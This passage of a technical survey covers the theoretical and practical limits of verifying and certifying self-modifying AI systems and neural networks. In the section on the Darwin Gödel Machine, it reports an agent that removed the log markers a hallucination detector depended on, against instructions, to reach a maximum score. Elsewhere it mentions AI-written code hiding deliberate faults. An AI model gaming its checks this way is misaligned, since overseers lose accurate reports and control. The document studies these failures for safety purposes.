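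The main drawback is that the gate refuses some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that decide whether a new program is an improvement on the present one. It uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. If the present program scores 0, then by a diagonal argument every automatic gate that always gives a verdict is wrong about some candidate. That candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

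They also show that weakening the requirement does not solve the problem. No algorithm can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. A gate that makes random choices cannot keep its chance of error below one third on every case, because an ordinary program could then work through all the possible choices and take the majority verdict. A gate that accepts only proposals proved to be improvements is sound, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Moser and colleagues note that these results do not constrain a gate that consults a person, since a person is not an algorithm that always halts.

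*Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* objects to agents based on logical proof for another reason. Any proof about the environment must start from assumed probabilities, so its conclusions are no more reliable than statistical ones. This objection is fair for the proof that the robot will keep out of the zone, because that proof assumes the robot's sensors and map are accurate. It does not apply to the part showing that the planner cannot alter the gate, because that part concerns only the program.

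### Trusting a successor

The gate in this design never changes. Another design might let the robot replace the gate as well, perhaps with one that finds proofs faster or handles longer ones. The new gate would also install planners only after finding proofs in $F$, so it seems as trustworthy as the old one.

To approve the new gate by its usual standard, the robot has to prove in $F$ that every change the new gate might make is safe. From the new gate's code, it can prove that the gate will make a change only if $F$ proves that the change is safe. It must also prove that if $F$ proves a change safe, the change is safe. By Löb's theorem, $F$ can prove this only for changes that it already proves safe. The robot would therefore have to examine in advance every change that its successor might make, which defeats the purpose of having a more capable successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello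 Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

One way around it is to let each version approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let $T_{k+1}$ consist of $T_k$ plus, for every statement $\varphi$, the axiom that if $T_k$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. A robot that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that relies on proofs in $T_{99}$, because $T_{100}$ contains the implications it needs. That successor can approve one that uses $T_{98}$, and so on. After 100 replacements, the robot uses $T_0$ and cannot approve a successor that relies on proofs in $T_0$. Starting with $T_{1000}$ only postpones this, and each version can prove less than the one before.

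Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions in which the chain never ends. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness (2013)* explains that each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. One construction gives agent number $n$ a theory that trusts the next agent's theory provided that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each agent can check this condition for its own $n$ by calculation. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the condition holds for all numbers, which keeps the theories from proving their own soundness.

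Too much trust in successors causes a different problem. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel, and every night it may hand the task to a new version of itself. It reasons that its successor will delay the delivery only after proving that the parcel will still arrive. Since it trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that the parcel will arrive even if the robot does nothing today. Every version reasons the same way, so the parcel is never delivered. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox and show that it can arise when a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. A deadline prevents it, because the last version before the deadline cannot pass the task on.

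### Other remedies

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, replaces proof with probability. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities resemble prices in a betting market, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. One result is a form of self-trust. If the algorithm learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 0.9, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 0.9 or more.

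An agent could use such probabilities to approve a successor that is very probably safe, without proving that its own reasoning is sound. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Small risks also accumulate. If each of 100 replacements independently has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 63 per cent.

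*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents (2024)* changes the rules of reasoning instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and presents two new logics that avoid the inconsistency.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents (2016)* proposes building agents that have no incentive to modify themselves. It defines ways of valuing the future for which every optimal policy essentially leaves the agent unmodified. The result applies to agents that choose optimally, so it gives no guarantee for a trained network that only approximates one.

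For a hospital, a simpler remedy is usually enough. The gate can accept a replacement if $F$ proves that the new gate accepts only proofs the old one would accept. $F$ can often prove this without proving its own soundness, because the claim only compares two programs. The hospital still has to assume that $F$ is sound, as it does for any other proof. The robot can then adopt faster gates indefinitely, but it can never adopt a stronger theory than $F$ without asking somebody outside. The Löbian obstacle is therefore serious for a system that has to justify all its future changes to itself, but much less serious for one that answers to an external certifier.

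### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a system that rewrites itself only after a proof is older than this debate. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that deals with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts with axioms about the hardware, the possible environments, the program's own initial code and a utility function, which measures expected future success. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

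$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching})$$

When it finds one, it runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The value of waiting includes all the better rewrites that the present program might find later, so an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls it globally optimal. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

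Schmidhuber also says that any such proof automatically covers all further self-modifications that the rewrite affects. This is true of any proof that exists, but Löb's theorem makes some of these proofs hard to obtain. If the new program will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs, the machine cannot simply assume that those later rewrites will be good. Some rewrites avoid this problem, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. There, the machine may only need to prove that the time saved outweighs the small overhead of the change.

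Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove any rewrite useful. In practice, nobody knows how to write axioms from which to prove that a change to a modern AI system will help.

### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example of this difficulty in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A new tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent whose language model is used to a different set-up, even if the tool seems certain to help. They therefore dropped the requirement for a proof and let the system use test results to decide which changes to keep.

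Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and some code that gives it two tools. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The modified agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
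4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did better than both a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that kept only the latest agent. Useful changes included finer tools for editing files and a procedure for choosing the best of several attempts. Many of these gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

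These are real improvements in programming ability, but the gate admits any agent that can still edit code, and an agent's score affects only how often the system builds on it. The score can also overstate programming ability. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. Such gaps are common when one picks the best of many candidates by their results on a small sample.

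A second experiment shows a more serious failure. The language model sometimes pretended to use a tool and invented the result, and Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to reduce this. To detect invented results, they relied on markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it really used a tool. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found nothing wrong, although the problem remained. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. This kind of cheating occurred even though the agents could not see the scoring functions, and it was more frequent when they could.

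Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every modification and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. The agents could not change the language model's weights or the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents.

Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent (2026)*, Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems (2026)* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so a test before the task does not cover the tools it will use by the end. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score on programming tasks is a poor predictor of how well it can improve itself further. They instead select agents by a measure based on how well each agent's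 descendants perform. This may make the search more effective, but the test results are still not a guarantee.

### How accepted changes can add up to harm

A gate based on tests can accept harmful updates even if nobody cheats. Moser and colleagues give an example with a time limit. Suppose a robot can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to pass the test, so its test score is 0. The first update makes the robot fast enough at one task but unable to do another. The score rises to 1, and the gate accepts the update because the test already counted the lost task as a failure. After five such updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the robot can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

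This gate makes no mistakes by its own standard, since every update it accepts raises the score. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow if the system adapts to the schedule of these checks.

Adding more tests does not solve the problem in general either. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of versions in which version $t$ passes tests 0 to $t$ but would fail test $t+1$. A hospital that adds one test for each new version would approve every version, even though each is faulty. The sequence is artificial, and the hospital could catch the fault by choosing its next test less predictably.

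### Permanent certificates

A certificate that a robot will always obey the zone rule covers every possible run, whatever the robot learns along the way. If experience can lead the robot to adopt any program, some possible experience leads it to adopt one that drives into the zone. The correct verdict on such a learner is therefore "no", and reaching it doesn't require an undecidability theorem.

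Undecidability matters when it is unclear which programs the robot could adopt. If the class of robots is broad enough, no algorithm can determine in every case whether learning could lead to a violation. A certifier can still permanently approve a learning robot if a proof covers everything it could learn, or if a gate that the robot cannot bypass blocks every change that has not been proven to avoid violations. Such approval does not guarantee how well the robot will do its job after years of learning, and approval that depends on the gate lapses if the manufacturer replaces it.

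## Finite machines and limited time

The strongest general objection to the undecidability results is that a computer with finite memory has only finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle determine whether any real robot obeys the zone rule or answers every request. This is correct, but it leaves out how long the algorithm would take.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that engineers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems. They propose that engineers instead start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property.

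The main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a fixed number of layers always halts. Suppose the input has $L$ bits and a program called the judge can tell whether an output is acceptable for a given input. One can then run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and have the judge check each output. This determines whether every output is acceptable, but trying every possible prompt is infeasible for a language model.

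Halting suits this method unusually well because the total running time is the sum of the parts' running times. Combining parts can destroy other properties. For example, a delivery robot and a medicine cabinet might each wait forever for the other's message.

A language model produces each token in a fixed time, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly until it outputs a stop marker may never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time. The counter is the better choice, because the penalty guarantees halting only if the system maximises that utility. However, a hospital would probably restart its robot when the counter ran out, and if the robot's memory survives the restart, the restarts form another loop.

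Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. That is true if the possible inputs are finite in number, but not in general. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample with essentially the same construction as the railway example, where the control software always halts but no algorithm can determine in every case whether some input leads to an accident. The proposal must therefore also limit the inputs. A counter on the robot's whole lifetime does this, since the robot can sense only finitely many different sequences of situations before it stops.

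Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable alignment question may still be intractable, and that a system whose alignment is decidable may turn out to be misaligned. As a more practical option, they suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it and substituting a harmless default for any output the judge rejects. This avoids checking $2^L$ inputs, but someone still has to write the judge, which they consider the main difficulty.

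### Why an always-correct checker is slow

If the hospital only needs to know whether a program will do something forbidden within its first $T$ steps, it can find out by running the program for $T$ steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can give the right answer for every program much sooner than this, even by reading the program.

The proof is a diagonal argument with a deadline. Let $D$ be a checker that receives a program and a number $T$ and always gives the correct verdict. Consider a program $d_T$ that works as follows:

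1. It obtains a copy of its own text.
2. It runs $D$ on that text and the number $T$.
3. If $D$ answers "permitted", it performs the forbidden action. If $D$ answers "forbidden", it stops.

If the verdict arrived with enough time left for $d_T$ to act, it would be wrong either way. Since $D$ is always right, the verdict must arrive too late. The program then does nothing forbidden in its first $T$ steps, so "permitted" is the correct answer.

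Running $D$ inside another program slows it down, on an ordinary computer by at most a constant factor. If $t$ is the time that $D$ takes to judge $d_T$, then for large $T$

$$t \ge \frac{T}{c}$$

where $c$ depends on the checker but not on $T$. The program $d_T$ is short because it contains $T$ only as a number. Raising the limit to a trillion steps adds about 40 bits to the program, while the checker's work grows in proportion to the limit.

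*Free Agency and Determinism* describes one precedent for this idea, Seth Lloyd's argument about predicting decisions that have a deadline. Such predictions are computable, but a diagonal method from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns shows that any general way of making them must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

Pérez-Acle concludes that in the worst case a pre-check cannot be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, which blocks the forbidden action if it occurs. The sandbox's advantage is greater for a robot, because a pre-check must cover every history the robot could have, while the sandbox handles only the one that happens. The theorem concerns a program with one fixed input, but a robot that can meet two situations per cycle has over a million possible histories after 20 cycles.

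The theorem does not apply to a checker that receives a proof along with the program. A manufacturer may have a short proof that saves the hospital nearly all the work. Computer scientists do not know whether every correct verdict of this kind has a short, quickly checkable proof, and few expect so. If every one did, every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have such proofs.

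### Machines with m bits of memory

A program with no inputs and $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so showing that it never does something only requires showing that it doesn't do it in the first $2^m$ steps. The time-limited theorem therefore seems to imply that checking such programs takes about $2^m$ steps.

Pérez-Acle draws roughly this conclusion, but the proof does not fully support it. With $T=2^m$, the difficult program has a text of about $m$ bits, but it also has to run the checker, which may need more than $m$ bits of memory, so it may not be one of the programs in question. Computer scientists do know that the problem for programs with $m$ bits of memory is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in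 the class. Most computer scientists believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

Melo and colleagues overstate the memory needed to verify programs without inputs. They say that verifying a computer takes a much larger computer, which itself needs an even larger one to verify it. But a checker can run a program with $m$ bits of state while counting steps up to $2^m$, which takes about $2m$ bits plus a fixed amount for the checker's own code. The main obstacle is time, because the checker may have to run the program for all $2^m$ steps.

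One recommendation is to limit a system to something like $2^{80}$ states instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ states per second would examine all $2^{80}$ in two weeks, but ten more bits of memory would raise that to 39 years. Eighty bits hold only ten characters of ordinary text, so a limit this low is realistic for a small controller but not for a robot that stores a map.

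### Adversarial programs and random programs

Pérez-Acle ran the diagonal argument on eight simple checkers, generating for each one the program that consults it and does the opposite. The time limits ranged from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the whole limit, and it was right at all eight limits. The other seven were wrong every time:

- two simulated the program for only part of the limit ($T/2$ or $\sqrt{T}$ steps)
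- one searched the text for the forbidden operation
- one judged by the program's length
- two always gave the same answer
- one flipped a coin

The coin flips came from a fixed seed, so the program could reproduce them. Against truly random flips it would have succeeded only about half the time.

The results for random programs were very different. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, each with 4 to 24 instructions, and excluded those whose safety no sound method could settle. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of these misbehaved almost immediately. For each test length, the table shows the share of unsafe programs missed at the program size where that share was largest.

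| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed, at most |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 64 steps | 2 programs in all |
| 128 steps or more | None |

The 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of unsafe programs with 24 instructions, so a test that is long enough for small programs may be too short for larger ones.

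Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. The test for leaked secrets compares what a program publishes in two runs. After 4,096 steps, it still wrongly rejected some compliant programs, at most 0.37 per cent for any program size. All the wrongly rejected programs publish the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds.

Random programs of 24 instructions are a poor model of a delivery robot. The robot's monthly maintenance routine may first run after millions of cycles, so the experiment doesn't show that 128 steps are enough to check it. But it does show that hard cases can be very rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. How much this helps a certifier depends on where the programs come from. A manufacturer who wants to hide a fault can choose a worst case, and so could an AI system that writes its own code. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,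 an attacker can even plant flaws that no efficient inspection will find, at least in some kinds of system.

### One finite machine and all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita replies differently to Melo and colleagues. An algorithm can check any one finite machine, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs a guarantee that holds for all finite hardware configurations, and that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules this out.

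Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them. For example, the objects can be moments and tape cells, with relations that record which symbol each cell holds at each moment. A sentence of first-order logic describes such a structure using "and", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that the set of sentences true in all finite structures is not confirmable, provided the vocabulary includes at least one relation between two objects.

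The proof turns the halting problem into a question about tables. For any Turing machine $M$, one can write a sentence $\varphi_M$ that is true of a table exactly when the table correctly records $M$ running from its start until it halts. Such a table exists if and only if $M$ halts, so

$$\neg\varphi_M \text{ is true in every finite structure} \iff M \text{ never halts}.$$

If truth in all finite structures were confirmable, one could confirm that a machine never halts, which is impossible.

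The theorem is correct, but "finite" is misleading here. Although each table is finite, tables can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem covers runs of every length on tapes of every length, which is the original halting problem. The theorem does not settle whether an algorithm can check a robot with a gigabyte of memory.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is relevant when a company sells one program for computers of every memory size and wants an automatic method to prove such programs safe on all of them. The same difficulty arises in verifying fleets of any size. Someone may still be able to prove by induction that a particular program is safe for every memory size.

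Gumbau Mezquita argues that the guarantee must be universal because self-modification could produce any configuration next. But rewriting code does not add memory, so a robot with $m$ bits of memory still has at most $2^m$ states, including every program it could write for itself. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for an agent that can rent more computers, unless its operator limits how many it can rent.

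Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking even a single finite environment can be PSPACE-hard, which is a better answer to the finite-machine objection. However, Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that if P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential. This does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and there are running times between polynomial and exponential.

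### Why neural networks are hard to verify

A neural network with fixed weights and no loop is a finite calculation, but verifying it can still be very hard. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The usual verification problem specifies a range for each input to a neural network and a condition describing forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether any input within these ranges produces a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because running the network once on an offending input confirms the violation.

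To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one can encode logic puzzles as networks. In the 3-SAT problem, one has a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single unit can detect whether this clause fails:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-(1-b)-c\big)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the clause is false}\\ 0 & \text{if it is true}\end{cases}$$

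The network's first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, so $y_1\ge 1$ exactly when every clause is true.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow cheating. A second output prevents this:

$$y_2=\sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big)$$

Each term is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Therefore, some input gives both $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP.

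The bend in the ReLU function makes the problem hard. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, if every unit just output its weighted sum $z$, the problem would reduce to linear programming, which has fast algorithms. With ReLU, each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Fixing which units are on makes the problem linear again, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations.

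Verifiers avoid trying most of these combinations. They first compute limits on the sum each unit can receive over the whole range of inputs. If a unit's sum always lies between 2 and 5, the unit is always on, and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. If the sum can have either sign, the verifier may split the problem into two cases and compute tighter limits in each, a method called branch and bound. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier may need exponentially many splits, while an incomplete one uses a polynomial-time approximation.

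Networks that run in a loop are even harder to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks whose output becomes their next input and whose layers have only four units. The task is to estimate the most extreme output over at most $T$ repetitions. This is NP-hard if the checker's running time may grow polynomially with $T$, and NEXP-hard if it may grow only polynomially with the number of digits in $T$. NEXP-hardness means that the worst case provably takes exponential time. Without a limit on repetitions, the task is undecidable, but only if the network computes with exact numbers, because rounding on a real computer leaves only finitely many states.

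Networks that are hard to verify do not seem to be isolated exceptions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports Soltanalian's result that, even with a little random noise added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise unless NP-complete problems are easy. How hard it is to verify the networks people actually train remains an open empirical question.

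### What network verifiers can do now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in an annual competition that measures progress in neural network verification. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

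The largest network had 138 million parameters and classified photographs. Others included small vision transformers with two or three layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest of these networks.

Many of the problems concern only small changes to one input. For example, a verifier may have to prove that a network gives an image the same label after any change of at most 1/255 of the range of each pixel. These changes can produce an enormous number of images, but all of them look like the original. A hospital robot will also encounter scenes unlike any of the tested images.

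One set of problems, closer to the hospital's zone rule, covers control systems with two to six variables, such as position and speed. The verifier has to prove, for every state in a bounded region, that a proposed safe set contains no forbidden state and that the system never leaves the set once inside. This is the induction that establishes a safety property, applied to a network with a few thousand parameters.

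Another set concerns classifiers that detect whether a user is asking for medical advice or asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on a box of such lists. The proof covers every list in the box, but there is no proof that the language model will turn a new wording of the question into a list inside it.

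Hard cases also arise when nobody has deliberately constructed them. The competition report describes six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about these networks, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent of them overall and 14 per cent for one network. Training networks to be certifiable also reduces their accuracy. The most accurate of the six labelled 85 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60 per cent as both correct and stable under small changes.

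Verification tools make mistakes. α,β-CROWN had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT had 94. A new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late programming error. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounded numbers, so a verdict can change when an output lies very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

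### Soundness, completeness and speed

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines several of these limits into a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means running in time polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these properties are possible together. An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete but slow. A tool that only computes approximate limits can be sound and fast but incomplete, and a verifier that approves everything is complete and fast but not sound.

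Agarwal supports the trilemma with two arguments and claims that each would hold without the other. The first argument, which is correct, concerns computation time. If P differs from NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all ReLU networks, because such a verifier would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The second argument is statistical and resembles Moore's. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may respond identically to all of them.

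Agarwal illustrates this with a simple family of systems. Each has a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if $\theta\le0.05$. The systems with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only for inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input there cannot tell them apart.

But the same paper defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, including $\theta$, so the verifier can compare $\theta$ with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast for the whole family. Even a black-box tester needs only one input, $x=0.05$. If the system outputs 1 there, its threshold is below 0.05, and if it outputs 0, the threshold is 0.05 or more. Refusing every system that outputs 0 is sound, and it wrongly refuses only the system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that $n$ tests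 must leave a gap of at least $1/(2(n+1))$, but in that proof the alignment limit is set after the tester has chosen the inputs.

The general mistake is to assume that a verifier learns about inputs only by trying them. Suppose a network computes the distance a robot keeps from a patient, in metres, and its last step is

$$y=1+\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

The distance is then at least one metre for every possible $z$, and a verifier can prove this without running the network. Network verifiers apply the same kind of reasoning to whole ranges of inputs. Agarwal even cites α,β-CROWN as a tool that soundly certifies bounded ranges, each containing infinitely many inputs if the inputs are treated as exact numbers.

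The two arguments are therefore not independent, contrary to the claim. If P equalled NP, a verifier could analyse any ReLU network in polynomial time, and the statistical argument would not prevent it from being sound and complete, because that argument limits only black-box tests. Gumbau Mezquita gives a better argument, deriving the same trilemma from PSPACE-hardness without any statistical premise.

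The trilemma applies to verifiers that must handle every network in a broad class, so it does not rule out fast proofs about particular networks. A hospital that insists on soundness and a time limit has to refuse any network on which the verifier runs out of time. However, the difficulty of verification depends on how a network is built as well as on what it does. For example, one set of competition problems uses a program called Relusplitter, which makes networks harder to verify without changing their behaviour. A manufacturer whose network is too hard to verify can try simplifying or retraining it until the verifier finishes in time.

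## Properties and designs that can still be certified

A manufacturer can redesign a system until a verifier can check it. Regulators have some freedom too, because they choose the requirement, and some requirements are much easier to certify than others.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks two separate questions about a requirement: whether the violating programs are confirmable by finite evidence, and whether the compliant ones are. The programs take a number as input and may run forever. They can do three visible things, which are to perform a forbidden action, publish a value and return an answer. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements:

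- **Safety:** the program never performs the forbidden action.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same values whichever of two secrets it receives.
- **Response:** the program eventually answers every input.

If the programs can carry out any computation, the answers are as follows.

| Requirement | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
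| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

For safety, the evidence of a violation is the number of steps after which the forbidden action occurs, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. Compliance has no such evidence in general. An example is the robot that enters the marked zone if Goldbach's conjecture fails. Pérez-Acle tested a program of this kind for up to a million steps, in which it examined every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. A similar program, which misbehaves if it finds a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001, so the test can detect violations that occur within the steps it runs.

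A proof of the conjecture would provide the missing evidence for this program. No general method can provide it for every safe program, because the same method could confirm that each Turing machine that runs forever never halts, and no method can do that.

The response requirement needs two constructions, both based on a Turing machine $M$.

1. On input $n$, the first program runs $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ has halted by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers 0. If $M$ never halts, the program answers every input. If $M$ halts after 1,000 steps, the program answers only the inputs below 1,000. Confirming that this program complies would confirm that $M$ never halts.
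2. The second program ignores its input, runs $M$ and answers 0 if $M$ halts. It violates the requirement exactly when $M$ never halts, so confirming the violation would again confirm that $M$ never halts.

Leaks can be hard to confirm because a program that has published nothing may still publish something later. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first runs another program $M$ and publishes 0 only if $M$ halts. It leaks the secret exactly when $M$ never halts. A leak is easy to confirm if the program publishes the secret itself. Every leak could be confirmed under a stricter requirement that the program publish the same values at the same steps whether the secret is 0 or 1, because any difference would appear in a finite record.

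Confidentiality was also harder to settle than safety in Pérez-Acle's experiment with all programs of up to four instructions. Sound methods settled safety for nearly all of the programs, but the same methods settled confidentiality for only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct classification was known.

### Requiring something visible

Pérez-Acle's second theorem describes every confirmable requirement about visible behaviour. Let a pattern $\beta$ be a finite record of events on finitely many inputs. A program extends $\beta$ if it does everything in the record, in the same order, and possibly more afterwards. The set $C$ of compliant programs is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list a collection $\mathcal{B}$ of patterns such that

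$$C = \{\,p : p \text{ extends some } \beta \in \mathcal{B}\,\}$$

The proof is simple in one direction. A verifier can confirm that a program complies by running it until its behaviour matches a pattern on the list. The other direction uses programs whose behaviour changes if a Turing machine halts.

A requirement can therefore fail to be confirmable in two ways. A compliant program may be able to break the requirement later, as with the zone rule. Or compliance may require more than any finite part of a program's behaviour, as with the rule about answering every request.

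A quick way to apply the theorem is to imagine a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. If this program complies with a rule and some other program does not, then compliance is not confirmable, because any program that has done nothing so far might still break the rule later.

Pérez-Acle draws a design rule from this, which is to require the system to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting or calling an audit routine on a particular input. The hospital could require its robot to make a log entry before its first delivery. Once the robot has made the entry, nothing it does later changes that fact.

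One record covers a single run, but the requirement applies to every run. A certifier can still confirm in principle that the requirement is met if the robot can sense only finitely many different situations in each cycle. If the entry comes first in every possible run, there is a fixed number of cycles within which it appears in all of them. The certifier can check this by trying all sequences of situations up to that length, although there may be too many to try in practice.

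The design rule is useful in fewer cases than its examples suggest. It suits start-up checks and other events that need to happen only once. "Make a log entry before every delivery" is a safety property, because it forbids deliveries without an entry, and a robot that has logged a thousand deliveries might fail to log the next one. A log entry also does not make a delivery safe. A hospital needs a different approach for most of what it cares about.

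### Separators

A hospital does not have to judge every program correctly. Let $P$ be the set of compliant programs and $O$ the set of those it is obliged to approve. It needs a checkable set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

Such a set is a separator, meaning that it contains every program the hospital must approve and none that violates the requirement. It may or may not contain other compliant programs.

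By Pérez-Acle's theorem about separators, a verifier that must always reach a verdict can meet both obligations exactly when some separator is decidable. If the verifier may leave some applications pending forever, the separator need only be confirmable. The proof takes two lines, because the programs that a successful verifier approves form a separator, and a procedure for checking a separator is a successful verifier. The theorem is useful because it changes the question from whether one can judge all programs to which programs somebody needs approved.

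The separator is trivial to check if $O$ contains only programs that load a number and return it, but if $O$ contains every program in $P$, the hospital still faces the original problem. Making some approvals optional does not always help. Suppose a manufacturer may mark any application as urgent, and the hospital must approve all urgent applications for compliant programs but may decline any others. Any program can arrive marked urgent, so the hospital still has to recognise every compliant program.

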